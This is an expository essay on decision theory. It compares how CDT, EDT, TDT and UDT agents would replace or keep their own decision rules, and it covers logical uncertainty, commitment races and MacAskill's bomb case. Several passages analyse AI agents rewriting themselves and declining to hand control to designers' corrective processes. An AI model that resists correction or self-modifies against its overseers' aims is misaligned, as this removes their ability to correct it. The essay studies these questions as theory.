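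Yudkowsky counted Parfit's hitchhiker among the problems TDT had solved. That is hard to reconcile with full updating, since a traveller who updates on having reached town can save $1,000 by not paying. If a TDT agent would not pay, the problem gives it another reason to install a successor.

### The general pattern

In each case, the agent takes the standard it already uses for acts, applies it to whole policies, and fixes its beliefs at the adoption time. The successor is an updateless version of the original theory, frozen at that moment. If V<sub>D,t</sub>(π) is the value that theory *D* assigns at time *t* to installing π, the successor carries out

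π\* = argmax<sub>π</sub> V<sub>D,t</sub>(π)

V is the causal score for CDT, the evidential score for EDT, and a score based on logical dependence for TDT. If the problem is fair by the relevant standard, each theory's successor is a fixed point for the same reason that Son-of-CDT is.

The next table compares three successors adopted at 7am with an agent that has always followed UDT. In the last row, the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a stranger whose choices correlate with its own, although the two share no computation and neither can affect the other.

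| Problem | Son-of-CDT | Son-of-EDT | Son-of-TDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR blackmail, letter may come after 7am | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Newcomb's problem, scan at 6am, boxes closed at 7am | Both boxes | One box | One box | One box |
| Transparent boxes, scan at 6am, agent has seen the million by 7am | Both boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |
| Counterfactual mugging, Omega's model dates from 6am, agent does not know the result at 7am | Refuses | Pays | Pays | Pays |
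| Counterfactual mugging, agent knows at 7am that the coin landed heads | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| Stranger whose choices merely correlate with the agent's | Defects | Cooperates | Defects | Depends on the version |

The successors agree more often when they adopt their plans early, because fewer predictions have been made by then and the agents have learned less. Yudkowsky writes that EDT and CDT agents would both choose to imitate a TDT agent on a large class of problems, but that doesn't imply they would become the same agent. One participant in a discussion of self-improving AI said that CDT and EDT agents turn into different agents, and gave this as a reason not to expect intelligent beings to converge on one decision theory.

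The adoption time affects Son-of-CDT more than the other two. If one CDT agent adopts its successor at 7am and another does so at 8am, the successors will treat a scan taken at 7:30 differently, even if neither agent learns anything relevant in between. Two EDT agents in the same position would install the same policy, because the adoption time affects them only by determining which beliefs they freeze.

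The philosopher Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory depends less on the agent's history. It evaluates dispositions at a "critical point", the last natural opportunity to shape them before the choice. But if it evaluates them causally, it has a cut-off like Son-of-CDT's. Yudkowsky objected that an agent following the theory would still take both boxes if the predictor had used a snapshot of the universe from a billion years earlier. Evaluating dispositions with TDT would avoid this, but a TDT agent takes one box without considering dispositions.

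### Agents with different priors

Meacham proposes "cohesive decision theory", under which an agent performs the act that belongs to the comprehensive strategy that is best according to its initial beliefs. The agent would have bound itself to these acts at the outset if it could have, but it doesn't need willpower or any earlier commitment to perform them. The theory has a causal and an evidential version, which resemble updateless CDT and updateless EDT.

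It's unclear which beliefs count as initial. Meacham is uncomfortable with using the first beliefs an agent happened to have, since choosing them over, say, its last ones seems arbitrary. He prefers the agent's "ur-prior", the beliefs it ought to have if it had no evidence. Another possibility is the initial beliefs of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. Objective Bayesians hold that all agents should have the same ur-prior, while subjective Bayesians allow ur-priors to differ between agents.

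UDT agents with different priors can follow the same formula but have different policies. In the counterfactual mugging with stakes of $10 and $100, paying is worth $100 × (1 − *h*) − $10 × *h*, where *h* is the prior probability of heads. An agent whose prior gives heads a 50% chance values paying at $45 and pays, while one whose prior gives heads a 95% chance values it at $5 − $9.50 = −$4.50 and refuses.

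Both agents now see that the coin has landed heads. Two EDT agents with these priors would be certain of heads, and both would refuse. The UDT agents still act differently, because each uses its original value of *h* to choose its policy. If someone offers to swap their policies, the first agent expects to lose $45 from the swap and the second $4.50, so both decline.

In their tiling theorems, Demski and colleagues evaluate policies by the agent's own prior *p*. An agent covered by the theorems is therefore a fixed point whatever its prior, if its problems are fair. Even if only one prior is reasonable, as objective Bayesians hold, an agent with an unreasonable prior can be just as stable.

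A shared prior does not guarantee agreement either. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* compares updateless theories that use logical causation with those that use conditional probability, and argues for the second kind. It considers realistic agents that only approximate their theory, so twins run similar but not identical algorithms. Twins that use conditional probability cooperate reliably, but those that use logical causation do not, because changing the output of one algorithm need not change the output of the other.

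### The cost of crossing

An agent at one fixed point has no reason by its own standards to move to another, because its current policy already maximises the score it would use to judge the move.

Someone could still pay an agent to move from one fixed point to another, although this would make the problem unfair. Suppose that Newcomb's predictor scanned the agent at 6am and that the boxes are still closed. A Son-of-CDT agent would become a UDT agent for anything above $1,000, because it thinks that is all it would lose. A UDT agent would want more than $979,000 to become a Son-of-CDT agent. Converting a Son-of-CDT agent can be much more expensive in other problems. In the retro blackmail case, a Son-of-CDT agent that is certain the researcher will release her virus would want more than $50 million to become an agent that refuses to pay.

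Greater intelligence doesn't give an agent a reason to move from one fixed point to another. Yudkowsky's comparison between decision theories and utility functions illustrates this. An agent with a false belief about when the scan took place usually wants to correct it, because accurate beliefs help it get what it wants. An agent that wants paperclips has no similar reason to start wanting staples, because it would judge the change by how many paperclips resulted. Similarly, a Son-of-CDT agent judges a switch to UDT by its causal effects.

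The comparison is imperfect because a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser want different things, while a Son-of-CDT agent and a UDT agent may both want dollars. If they do, one might expect them to settle their disagreement by seeing which rule earns more.

But the two agents can agree about all the earnings and still disagree about which comparison to make. With a 6am scan, the UDT agent points out that UDT agents earn $979,000 more on average, while the Son-of-CDT agent points out that an agent who has already been scanned gains $1,000 by taking both boxes. Watching another thousand agents play would not change either figure. It would only confirm the Son-of-CDT agent's belief that the predictor is accurate.

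An agent that someone else modifies can end up at a different fixed point. The participant who doubted that intelligent beings would converge suggested that designers might make AI systems "decision-theoretically corrigible", by analogy with systems that accept correction of their goals. A system that maximised a frozen score would not have this property, so the designers would have to add it separately.

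### Could an agent see that its rule is arbitrary?

Bensinger has argued that someone who had adopted Son-of-CDT should then adopt UDT. He argues against a principle that Garfinkel calls "Don't Make Things Worse", under which it isn't rational to make a decision that will definitely make things worse. The principle helps explain CDT's appeal. An agent who follows it and sees that both boxes are full will take the extra $1,000.

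Son-of-CDT doesn't satisfy the principle. If the predictor scanned the agent after it adopted Son-of-CDT, the agent leaves the $1,000 behind, just as a UDT agent does. Bensinger says that such an agent has already given up what made CDT attractive, and is left with UDT plus an arbitrary cut-off that loses it money whenever a predictor scanned it too early. He asks why it wouldn't simply switch to UDT. Garfinkel replied that he didn't see the supposed ugliness and didn't consider elegance very relevant to whether a theory is correct.

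Bensinger's argument could persuade a person who accepted CDT because of some principle and then found that the successor violates it, but it would not change the choice of a program that only compares scores. The program may be able to describe its cut-off as arbitrary, but this doesn't change any score, and with a 6am scan it still calculates an expected loss of $1,000 from switching.

Even for a person, the argument doesn't settle which decision theory to adopt instead. Someone who cares about not making things worse could respond to the same discovery by trying to return to ordinary CDT. And if arbitrariness is a reason to leave a fixed point, it may also be a reason to leave some versions of UDT. If an agent's prior is an accident of its construction, that prior is as hard to justify as an adoption time of 7am. Choosing the ur-prior might solve this problem, but only if there is a single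 correct one.

### Leaving the question to philosophy

Dai suggests that an AI system should treat decision theory as an open philosophical question, which offers another way to choose between fixed points. On this view, UDT is one proposed answer within decision theory, which is itself a part of philosophy. Metaphilosophy, the study of how to do philosophy, is a level above both.

Any decision theory that people devise may have a flaw that other agents can exploit. An agent that follows it may also negotiate badly or be too slow to make the commitments it needs. Dai therefore thinks it would be better for a system to use superhuman amounts of computation to find and repair such flaws than to run any particular decision theory. The system would adopt one only when it concluded through philosophical reasoning that it was time to do so.

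A system that reasons philosophically, unlike a CDT agent looking for its own flaws, could ask why effects are the right thing to count. It could also test the theory against particular cases, as people do when they reject EDT because an EDT agent pays in XOR blackmail.

Yudkowsky questions how anyone could write such a system. He thinks philosophical problems are problems because nobody knows which procedure would give the right answer, not because people understand the calculation but can't finish it. If people had such a procedure, he argues, they could probably find the answer themselves with relatively little computing power. He compares the proposal to a program that supposedly needs a thousand years of processor time to solve the problem of free will. He accepts that success is possible in principle, but thinks designers are unlikely to know that their program would give the right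 answer if they had no idea how to solve the problem themselves.

Dai has argued for the opposite view. On the risk of bad philosophy, Dai worries less that the system would choose CDT or Son-of-CDT than that it would make a subtler mistake, such as simulating another agent for too long before a negotiation. If the other agent expects this, it has an incentive to commit to accepting only a deal that favors it, because the system will discover the commitment and have to respond to it.

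People make some progress in philosophy without being able to write down their method, which counts against the strongest reading of Yudkowsky's objection. But this doesn't show that designers could give a machine the same ability, or tell whether they had succeeded. Yudkowsky's alternative has a similar difficulty, since designers who choose the theory themselves must also get the philosophy right, and with less thinking power than the machine might have.

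Dai's proposal also has to be implemented before the system reaches a fixed point. Suppose a Son-of-CDT agent that was scanned at 6am can hand control to a philosophical program, which has probability *w* of concluding that the agent should follow UDT. By the agent's causal score, this possibility costs it $1,000 × *w*. If handing over control has no offsetting benefit, the agent will decline, even if it expects the philosophy to be excellent. Someone who wants philosophical reasoning to decide which theory the agent follows must therefore give that reasoning authority over rewrites from the beginning.

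## Does an updateless agent still endorse itself when its thinking is limited?

A UDT agent that has compared every policy using its prior has no reason to change the one it chose. But to make that comparison, it has to know everything its prior implies, including the mathematical consequences, and no real agent does. Real agents keep learning things by calculating them, without observing anything new. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about something one could in principle calculate, such as the trillionth digit of pi. Demski and colleagues prefer the term "computational uncertainty".

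An agent with this kind of uncertainty must decide whether to update on its own calculations. Without updating, it may spend its life following a plan it made before it had thought about anything. But updating may give it a reason to replace itself, just as updating on a coin toss does.

### Beliefs from before the agent has thought

One argument for obeying the laws of probability is that a bookmaker could otherwise get the agent to accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets certain to lose it money. The argument assumes that the bookmaker knows exactly as much as the agent. This assumption is hard to apply to bets on mathematics, because a bookmaker with the same evidence can still win by calculating for longer. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, therefore sets a weaker standard that requires only that a reasoner's beliefs be hard to exploit.

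A logical inductor's beliefs improve with time, but its early beliefs can be almost anything. An agent following UDT does what it would have committed to at the start, so a logical inductor that followed UDT could bind itself to more or less arbitrary judgements.

This would matter less if the agent acted as if it had updated whenever that helped it. The counterfactual mugging with a biased coin, in which the agent first sees some demonstration flips, shows when UDT acts this way.

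In version A, where Omega considers only the flips the agent actually saw, paying is worth $100 × (1 − *h*) − $10 × *h*, where *h* is the probability of heads given those flips. This is positive if *h* is below 10/11. In version B, Omega pays out with probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying across every series of flips it might have seen.

Suppose there are ten demonstration flips and all land heads. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, this series had a probability of 1/11, and the next flip will land heads with probability 11/12. As judged from the prior, a policy of paying after ten heads has the following costs and benefits:

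- Cost in either version: $10 × 1/11 × 11/12 = $0.83
- Benefit in version A: $100 × 1/11 × 1/12 = $0.76
- Benefit in version B: $100 × 1/2 × 1/11 = $4.55

The agent refuses to pay in version A, where the other possible series of flips don't matter, and pays in version B, where they do. More generally, a UDT agent can consider a situation in isolation if its actions there have almost no effect on how likely other situations are or how well it does in them. Demski and colleagues would like an agent to treat its calculations the same way, but they don't yet know which conditions on its early beliefs would ensure this.

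A bad prior can do lasting damage when situations affect one another. In Demski's 2024 example, lizards in a place called Lizard World reward anyone whose policy is to refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth. Let *l* be the prior probability that the agent will find itself in Lizard World, and *R* the reward. With the usual stakes, a policy of paying is worth $45 × (1 − *l*) and a policy of refusing is worth *R* × *l*. If *l* is one half, any reward above $45 makes the agent refuse. If *l* is one in a million, the reward has to exceed about $45 million to make the agent refuse.

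The agent may live on Earth for decades and become certain that it is not in Lizard World, but it will keep refusing, because UDT uses the original value of *l*. Dai objected that ordinary Bayesians have a similar problem, since they might believe in a god who rewards people after death for not eating apples. Dai thought a reasonable prior would solve both problems. Demski replied that evidence can at least change an ordinary Bayesian's opinion of such a god, whereas UDT uses only the prior weight. Another reader suggested that worlds with the opposite incentives might cancel out the lizards' incentives. Demski accepted that the original claim was too strong, but didn't expect everything to cancel.

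### Learning the prediction too soon

Updating on calculations has its own drawback, which appears in Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem from the philosopher Gary Drescher. The predictor can't simulate the agent and relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power. The agent, however, can simulate the predictor completely.

Suppose the agent runs UDT but updates on its calculations. It simulates the predictor and learns what she has put in box B. The result of the simulation is a mathematical fact, so the agent gives it a probability of 1 whichever action it considers. If box B is full, taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking only box B is worth $1,000,000. If box B is empty, taking both is worth $1,000 and taking only box B is worth nothing. The agent takes both boxes in either case. The predictor can work this out without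 simulating anything, so she leaves box B empty and the agent gets $1,000.

A less powerful agent that couldn't run the simulation would treat the prediction as depending on its choice, take one box and get $1,000,000. An agent that expects to meet this predictor would therefore gain $999,000 by committing to one box before it runs the simulation, so UDT with updating on calculations is not a fixed point.

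Computing power is not always harmful, however. In a formal version of the problem, the agent and the predictor both search for proofs. One uses Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and the other uses ZFC, the standard axioms for set theory, which can prove that Peano arithmetic is reliable. If the agent uses ZFC, it can prove that box B is full exactly when it takes one box, so it takes one and gets $1 million. If the predictor uses ZFC, and only the agent can search without limit, the agent can find out what she predicted but can't prove that her system is reliable, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,000. This choice is arguably right, since the agent has no proof that she predicts correctly.

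The obvious remedy is for the agent to treat the simulation the way a UDT agent treats the sight of a full box in the transparent Newcomb problem, where it still takes only one box. But the agent then has to give some weight to a result it now knows is mathematically impossible.

The agent also has to decide which results to treat this way. Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on the problem, considers a mugging in which Omega uses the parity of the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin. An agent that might face this mugging has a reason not to update on the digit, but the digit could be useful for other purposes. If the agent knew that the digit's only other use would be to answer a quiz show question, it could commit to using the digit only there. But Soto points out that agents can rarely foresee all the uses of what they learn.

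### Commitment races

Bargainers can also lose by learning about each other. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents who choose entirely by expected consequences want to commit themselves as early as possible, sometimes with disastrous results. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. If one driver throws out the steering wheel and the other sees this in time, the other swerves and loses. If both throw out their wheels at once, they crash.

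Being early can mean committing at an early stage of an agent's own thinking, rather than early by the clock. As Kokotajlo explains, each agent learns about the other at some stage of its thinking, and gives in to any commitments it learns about before making its own. An agent that studies its opponent for longer is therefore more likely to find a commitment it has to give in to.

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) analyses a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor who foresees her policy and chooses his best response. Alice gets 0 if she drives straight and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he doesn't, and −10 if they crash. If her policy is to swerve whenever he drives straight, he will drive straight and she will get −1, but he will swerve if her policy is never to swerve, and she will get 0.

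But there may also be a "crazy" predictor who never swerves. If *c* is the probability that Alice faces him, never swerving is worth −10*c*. Swerving whenever the predictor doesn't is still worth −1, so that policy is better if *c* is above 1/10.

Now suppose two updateless agents meet, and each had assigned a probability below 1/10 to the other being committed to driving straight. If each also expected the other to exploit any willingness to swerve, both will have committed never to swerve. They crash and get −10 each, though no other policy was better under either agent's prior. More thought might have improved their estimates of *c*, but each had a reason to commit before thinking further.

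Agents that only want to be fair can end up in the same position. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies but define bullying slightly differently. System A regards any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution as bullying, while system B uses the Nash solution. Suppose they have 100 units to divide, and B can't use more than 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution makes their gains proportional to the most each could have got, which gives A about 67 and B about 33. If A insists on 67 and B insists on 50, their demands total 117 units, and each considers the other a bully.

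Yudkowsky doesn't accept that an updateless agent should fear information. In his view, the agent responds to whatever it learns as its past self would have wanted, so it never has to stay ignorant to keep its bargaining position. This is right about an agent that already has a good policy for everything it might learn. But Soto worries about how the agent gets such a policy, since it has to choose one using beliefs that may be very poor. It can't learn everything first and then decide what to ignore, because that decision would depend on what it had learned.

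Soto suggests that before an AI system commits to anything, designers could help by teaching it ideas that seem safe to learn. One candidate is safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the way agents bargain that leave none of them worse off. The Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on these improvements in April 2026.

### Games in which CDT comes out ahead

In some games, CDT agents do better than UDT agents even when no agent thinks for too long. In the tournament with 99 LDT agents, the single CDT agent scored higher than any of them. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Wei Dai, 2023) lists a version in which agents are paired at random among the field's unsolved problems.

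Suppose a fraction *x* of a large population runs CDT, the rest run UDT, and nobody can tell which is which. They play one-shot prisoner's dilemmas with the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. If the UDT agents cooperate, they average 2 × (1 − *x*), while the CDT agents average 3 × (1 − *x*) + *x* = 3 − 2*x*, which is 1 more for any *x*. If the UDT agents all defected, everyone would get 1, so the UDT agents do better by cooperating when *x* is below one half.

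When 10% of the population runs CDT, UDT agents average 1.8 and CDT agents 2.8. A UDT agent still has no reason to turn itself into a CDT agent, because the other UDT agents would reason the same way and everyone would get 1. UDT can therefore be a fixed point in a population where CDT agents score higher. But if agents with higher scores had more offspring, CDT would spread, at least until the UDT agents stopped cooperating.

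One proposed solution is for UDT agents to threaten to defect against everyone if anybody introduces a CDT agent. This could deter a programmer choosing what to build, but it would not deter evolution. One participant in the discussion gave the example of two children born into otherwise identical populations. Alice runs TDT like everyone around her, while Bob runs CDT because of a random mutation. They look the same to their neighbors, and Bob seems likely to have the happier life.

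A person may also beat a UDT machine because the machine is the better predictor. Suppose each names a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The person says 9, expecting the machine to predict this and say 1. If the machine simulates the person and updates on the result, it will say 1.

The machine could instead adopt a policy of always saying 5. If *t* is the probability that this leads the person to say 5 as well, and the person otherwise says 9, the policy is worth $5 × *t*, which is better than giving in if *t* is above one fifth. One reader of the literature argued that a machine with such a policy would get a reputation for not giving in. But a person who does not know the policy will not respond to it and will still say 9, so both get nothing.

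Dai's list also includes several problems about the agents themselves. People care especially about themselves, and such values are not reflectively consistent. Before someone is copied, for example, she may want neither copy to take $1 at a cost of $10 to the other, since she will be both of them. Afterwards, each copy cares only about its own money and takes the dollar. UDT avoids this by assuming that agents care only about how the world as a whole turns out. It also turns questions about the probability of being a particular observer into questions about preferences, but Dai doesn't know where those preferences should come from. Finally, UDT assumes that an agent can read its own source code. People can't, so it is unclear how they should judge whether their choices are logically correlated with anyone else's.

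Dai concluded that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT, may have been wrong to present FDT as a clear advance. He thought more philosophers might have been interested if the institute had said that this line of thought shows how puzzling decision theory is. By 2023, Dai was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track.

### Making UDT updateless about logic

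A decision theory built on logical induction faces two obstacles, according to *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*. The agent has to reason sensibly about actions it doesn't take, and it needs a way to be updateless about logical facts.

In 2015, Demski suggested that an agent could treat discoveries of logical inconsistency as observations. It would pretend that each set of axioms has a 25% chance of turning out inconsistent at the first step of checking, 12.5% at the second, and so on, for a total of 50%. Its policy would specify what to do after every series of results, including impossible ones. The agent would honor its bets about logic, because the case in which it won would keep its original weight. If it chose the whole policy by one fixed score, the argument for UDT 1.1 suggests that it would also be a fixed point, though Demski did not prove this. But it would rely permanently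 on a crude model in which mathematical contradictions turn up at random.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* describes an easier method. The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses its beliefs to choose a policy for acting on the results of a longer run. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent could commit to taking one box before the inductor had worked out what the predictor would do. If the first run is too short, the policy will rest on nearly arbitrary beliefs, but if it is too long, the agent will already have learned the prediction. As with Son-of-CDT's adoption time, an agent could be stable with any of several stopping points and have no reason to move to a better one. Demski did not expect the method to provide the insight that a real solution would.

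Soto and Demski's 2023 work on logically updateless decision-making added conditions to logical induction to define a version of UDT. Demski and colleagues later judged that this version was not very good, and it did not lead to a tiling theorem. Soto concluded that the agent still has to choose which facts to update on, and that the theory does not determine this choice.

There is also a technical problem. When an agent learns by thinking, it "observes" its whole new state of belief. But at any moment a logical inductor assigns probabilities to only a finite list of sentences, and a sentence describing all of those probabilities is far longer than any sentence on that list. The inductor therefore lacks the probabilities for its own later states of belief that UDT needs to compare policies. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat proposed extra rules for these very long sentences that allow the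 inductor's changes of mind to count as ordinary updates. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this and some other conditions would be enough for a tiling theorem, but as of 2025 they had not proved one.

Another suggestion is to update on calculations but not on observations. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking, and it would still take one box in many versions of Newcomb's problem. But it would refuse to pay in a mugging based on a digit of pi once it had calculated the digit. Its proposer thought such muggings would be rare, and that an agent could prepare for them by making a commitment or building another agent. An agent that prepares in this way is replacing itself, so the proposed decision theory is not a fixed point when the agent expects such muggings.

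More thinking may also change which other agents an agent resembles. When a person decides what an AI system should do in a thousand years, their choice probably correlates with other people's choices, whereas the system's eventual choice would correlate with those of other superintelligent systems. If the person follows an updateless version of EDT, they may not want the system to act on correlations that they can't use themselves. They would then build a successor with a different decision theory. Demski replied that a tiling theorem could assume that an act and an earlier commitment to it have the same correlations. The critic agreed that this assumption would probably remove the counterexample, but doubted that it would often be true in practice.

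### Open-minded updatelessness

Macé and colleagues consider agents that have failed to think of some possibility. A *closed-mindedly* updateless agent ignores any new idea and keeps to its plan. An *open-mindedly* updateless agent works out what prior it should have had at the start if it had known of the possibility, then follows the policy that is best by that prior among those consistent with its past actions.

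Suppose Alice has never imagined a predictor who refuses to swerve. Her policy is to drive straight, and she expects the predictor to swerve. When he doesn't, it occurs to her that he may be crazy. If she then decides that she should have given this a probability of one half, driving straight is worth −5 and swerving is worth −1, so an open-minded Alice swerves.

A normal predictor can take advantage of this. He drives straight on to give Alice the idea, and she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues also define an agent that revises its policy only when the revision can't be exploited this way. In this game, that agent would never swerve, and would crash into any crazy predictor it met. They prefer the exploitable version because its policy is best under the prior that Alice now accepts.

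Demski has proposed extending open-mindedness to priors in general. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, an online entry Demski last edited in May 2026, gives the aim as allowing some changes in probability without fully updating on evidence. One critic argued that ordinary UDT can already learn what it needs to. If an agent's prior says that a long calculation will reveal which of two envelopes contains $100 and which would cost it $10,000, its best policy is to do the calculation and open the envelope with $100. This example counters the claim that UDT can't learn at all, but it doesn't help with Lizard World, where a policy for one world has consequences in another.

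Demski has also considered treating the decision as a bargain between possible worlds. Suppose an agent has $500, and Omega asks it for $100 up to five times, using the same coin toss each time. For every payment the agent would make, it gets $10,000 if the coin landed the other way. To maximise expected value, it should pay all five times. If it instead maximises the product of its final wealth in the two cases, two payments give $20,500 × $300 = 6.15 million, three give $30,500 × $200 = 6.1 million, and five give zero, so the agent pays twice and then refuses. This costs it $14,850 on average compared with paying every time, but it keeps $300 if it loses the toss.

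The bargaining agent could still be a fixed point. The product is a score for whole policies, so the argument for UDT 1.1 would apply to an agent that used this score from the start and never changed the prior behind it. The argument may not apply to an agent that revises its prior, because its later self may use a different score.

Whether an updateless agent with limited thinking stays open-minded depends on how far it trusts the way new ideas would revise its beliefs. If Alice judges everything by her original prior, and someone warns her that a normal predictor could use a new idea to make her swerve, she will value staying open-minded at −1 and closing her mind at 0, so she will close it. But she may expect her later beliefs to be better than her present ones without knowing what they will be, as someone might trust a better-informed friend. If she expects to conclude that more than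 one predictor in ten is crazy, she will prefer to stay open-minded.

Demski thinks limited agents have a particular reason for this kind of trust. They can't list all their possible later beliefs, because those beliefs may be too complicated for them to consider in advance. An agent that could list them all could include a response to each in its original policy, and would not need to revise its prior.

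Macé and colleagues expect an open-minded agent to want a closed mind only under certain conditions. Staying open-minded might take too much computation, or the agent might fear acquiring beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now accept. Other agents might also treat it differently if it were closed-minded, for example because a closed-minded policy may be easier to simulate and therefore a more effective commitment. Commitment races are likely to meet this last condition, so an open-minded agent that expects one may close its mind before it has thought of possibilities that would have changed its plan.

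## Does endorsing itself make a decision theory correct?

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) and expects to meet predictors will conclude that it should stop using CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against the theory. They expect a correct decision theory to endorse its own use, and they prefer to reserve "rational" for procedures that the best theory of choice endorses. They give CDT credit for revealing its own flaws, but they don't think a theory can be the standard of rational choice if its followers should drop it as soon as possible.

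The argument has two premises. The first is that a correct theory does not recommend that its followers replace it, at least if they expect only fair problems. The second is that CDT does recommend this. Causal decision theorists can hardly deny the second premise, and Burgess and Joyce don't. They hold that a rational agent may want one thing before a prediction and the opposite afterwards, so the dispute is about the first premise.

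Even if the argument succeeds, it only rules out theories that don't endorse themselves. Son-of-CDT endorses itself, and so does an agent whose code refuses every change, so FDT's stability can't show that FDT is correct. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the further argument that FDT agents get more of what they want. They also argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should be rational to act as though one had, but they say this argument has force only because agents who act this way end up better off. They suggest that everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT. It would be strange if parents had to keep the correct theory from their children in case the children believed it and did worse.

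### Theories that advise against themselves

Derek Parfit, the philosopher behind the hitchhiker problem, argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that, under the correct theory of rationality, it could be rational to make oneself act irrationally. In a case he credits to the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the father opens his safe. Opening it probably wouldn't save them, because the robber would not want to leave witnesses. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him thoroughly irrational. The robber can see that threats no longer influence him and has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Parfit concludes that taking the drug was rational, but that what the man does under its influence is still irrational.

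Parfit also imagines that Satan rules the universe. Satan can't change which theory of rationality is best, but he can make believing it have bad effects by its own standard. According to the theory, people should then believe something else. Parfit calls such a theory "self-effacing" and denies that this would make it false.

The Satan example alone gives CDT little support, because Satan punishes people for holding a theory, and Yudkowsky and Soares set such problems aside as unfair. The robbery is more relevant, because the robber responds only to what threats would make the man do. But an FDT agent wouldn't need the drug to ignore the threats, since ignoring them is the better policy against a robber who can tell how it will respond. Parfit therefore assumes the point that Yudkowsky and Soares dispute when he concludes that the drugged man acts irrationally.

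Ben Garfinkel defends CDT by distinguishing two things that people call a decision theory. A criterion of rightness states which acts are rational, while a decision procedure is a method for choosing acts. William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) illustrates the difference with chess. The rules define winning as checkmating the opponent's king, but a player does better by following advice such as keeping the queen back early in the game than by thinking only about checkmate. Similarly, a utilitarian may believe that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, but also that people will produce more of it by keeping their promises without calculating.

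Garfinkel accepts that CDT, as a criterion, makes it rational to commit to Son-of-CDT. Concluding that the criterion is false requires a further premise, that a correct criterion is never self-effacing. He finds this premise less convincing than his principle "Don't Make Things Worse".

The two principles conflict. According to CDT, it is rational before the prediction to commit to leaving the $1,000 when both of Newcomb's boxes are full. If rational commitments lead only to rational acts, then leaving the money is also rational. But according to Garfinkel's principle, leaving it is irrational.

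Bensinger answers by objecting to falling back on CDT as a criterion and Son-of-CDT as a procedure. He argues that Son-of-CDT earns less than FDT and also breaks CDT's rule against making things worse. He thinks neither objection depends on a premise about self-effacement.

Garfinkel replies that the first complaint is circular. If procedures are scored by what adopting them would cause, Son-of-CDT scores highest by definition. It scores lower only on an evidential or logical measure, which a causal decision theorist has no reason to accept. Bensinger would compare the average utility agents actually get, since the theories disagree about what "expected utility" means. Garfinkel objects that someone who takes bad gambles and gets lucky has not chosen rationally. Averaging over many agents would remove the effect of luck, but there would still be disagreement about which agents to compare.

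Bensinger's second complaint depends on whether the rule applies to procedures as well as acts. Another participant in their exchange thought many people would apply it to both, since they would find it just as natural to say that a rational *person* never makes things worse. Garfinkel has a strong intuition about acts and almost none about policies. His position is at least consistent, because he can call the commitment rational and each later act that carries it out irrational, as Parfit does with the drug.

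### The bomb in the left box

MacAskill's best-known objection to FDT uses a principle much like Garfinkel's, called Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that knows the state of the world and the payoff of each option should choose the one with the highest payoff. MacAskill considers this a minimum requirement for any decision theory, and he devised a case in which FDT violates it.

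An agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking the right box costs $100. The left box is free, but the agent can see that it contains a bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of the agent and put a bomb in the left box only if she expected the agent to choose the right one. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining this and saying she had predicted that the agent would take the right box. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life ahead, and will never meet another predictor.

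CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. To see what an FDT agent does, let *D* be the loss from burning to death, in dollars, and let ε be the predictor's error rate. Two policies for an agent that sees a bomb have these average costs:

- Take the left box: ε × *D*
- Take the right box: about $100

An agent with the first policy nearly always finds the left box empty and pays nothing. That policy is better if *D* is less than $100/ε. Since ε is 10<sup>−24</sup>, FDT would recommend the right box only if *D* exceeded $10<sup>26</sup>. If burning to death is as bad as losing a trillion dollars, the policy of taking the left box costs a trillionth of a dollar on average, so the FDT agent takes the left box and burns.

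Abram Demski defends this choice. Before the prediction, an agent with that policy had only a one in a trillion trillion chance of seeing the bomb. Demski compares someone who complains about the result to a gambler who loses a bet he was that likely to win and then calls the bet foolish. He also objects to starting the story with the bomb already in view. He thinks a decision problem needs to explain how agents come to face it, because that explanation supplies the probabilities for judging policies. If there were no predictor and the agent had to choose between a bomb and a $100 fee, FDT would recommend paying the fee.

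MacAskill doubts that the prior should have this authority. Someone who initially expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since tasted both kinds and prefers hummus, should obviously choose hummus. Demski answers that the best policy according to the prior is to choose whichever sandwich one turns out to like. Demski is right, because what the person does after discovering a taste for hummus has no effect on the case in which they prefer avocado. In the bomb case, what the agent would do on seeing a bomb affects whether there is one, so the best act according to the prior differs from the best act according to the updated beliefs.

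As a reader pointed out, MacAskill also doesn't say whether the simulated agent saw a bomb in the left box. The objection works only if the predictor predicts how the agent responds to a visible bomb. If the simulated agent saw an empty left box, the prediction did not depend on what the agent does when it sees a bomb, so an updateless agent has no reason to take the left box and pays the $100.

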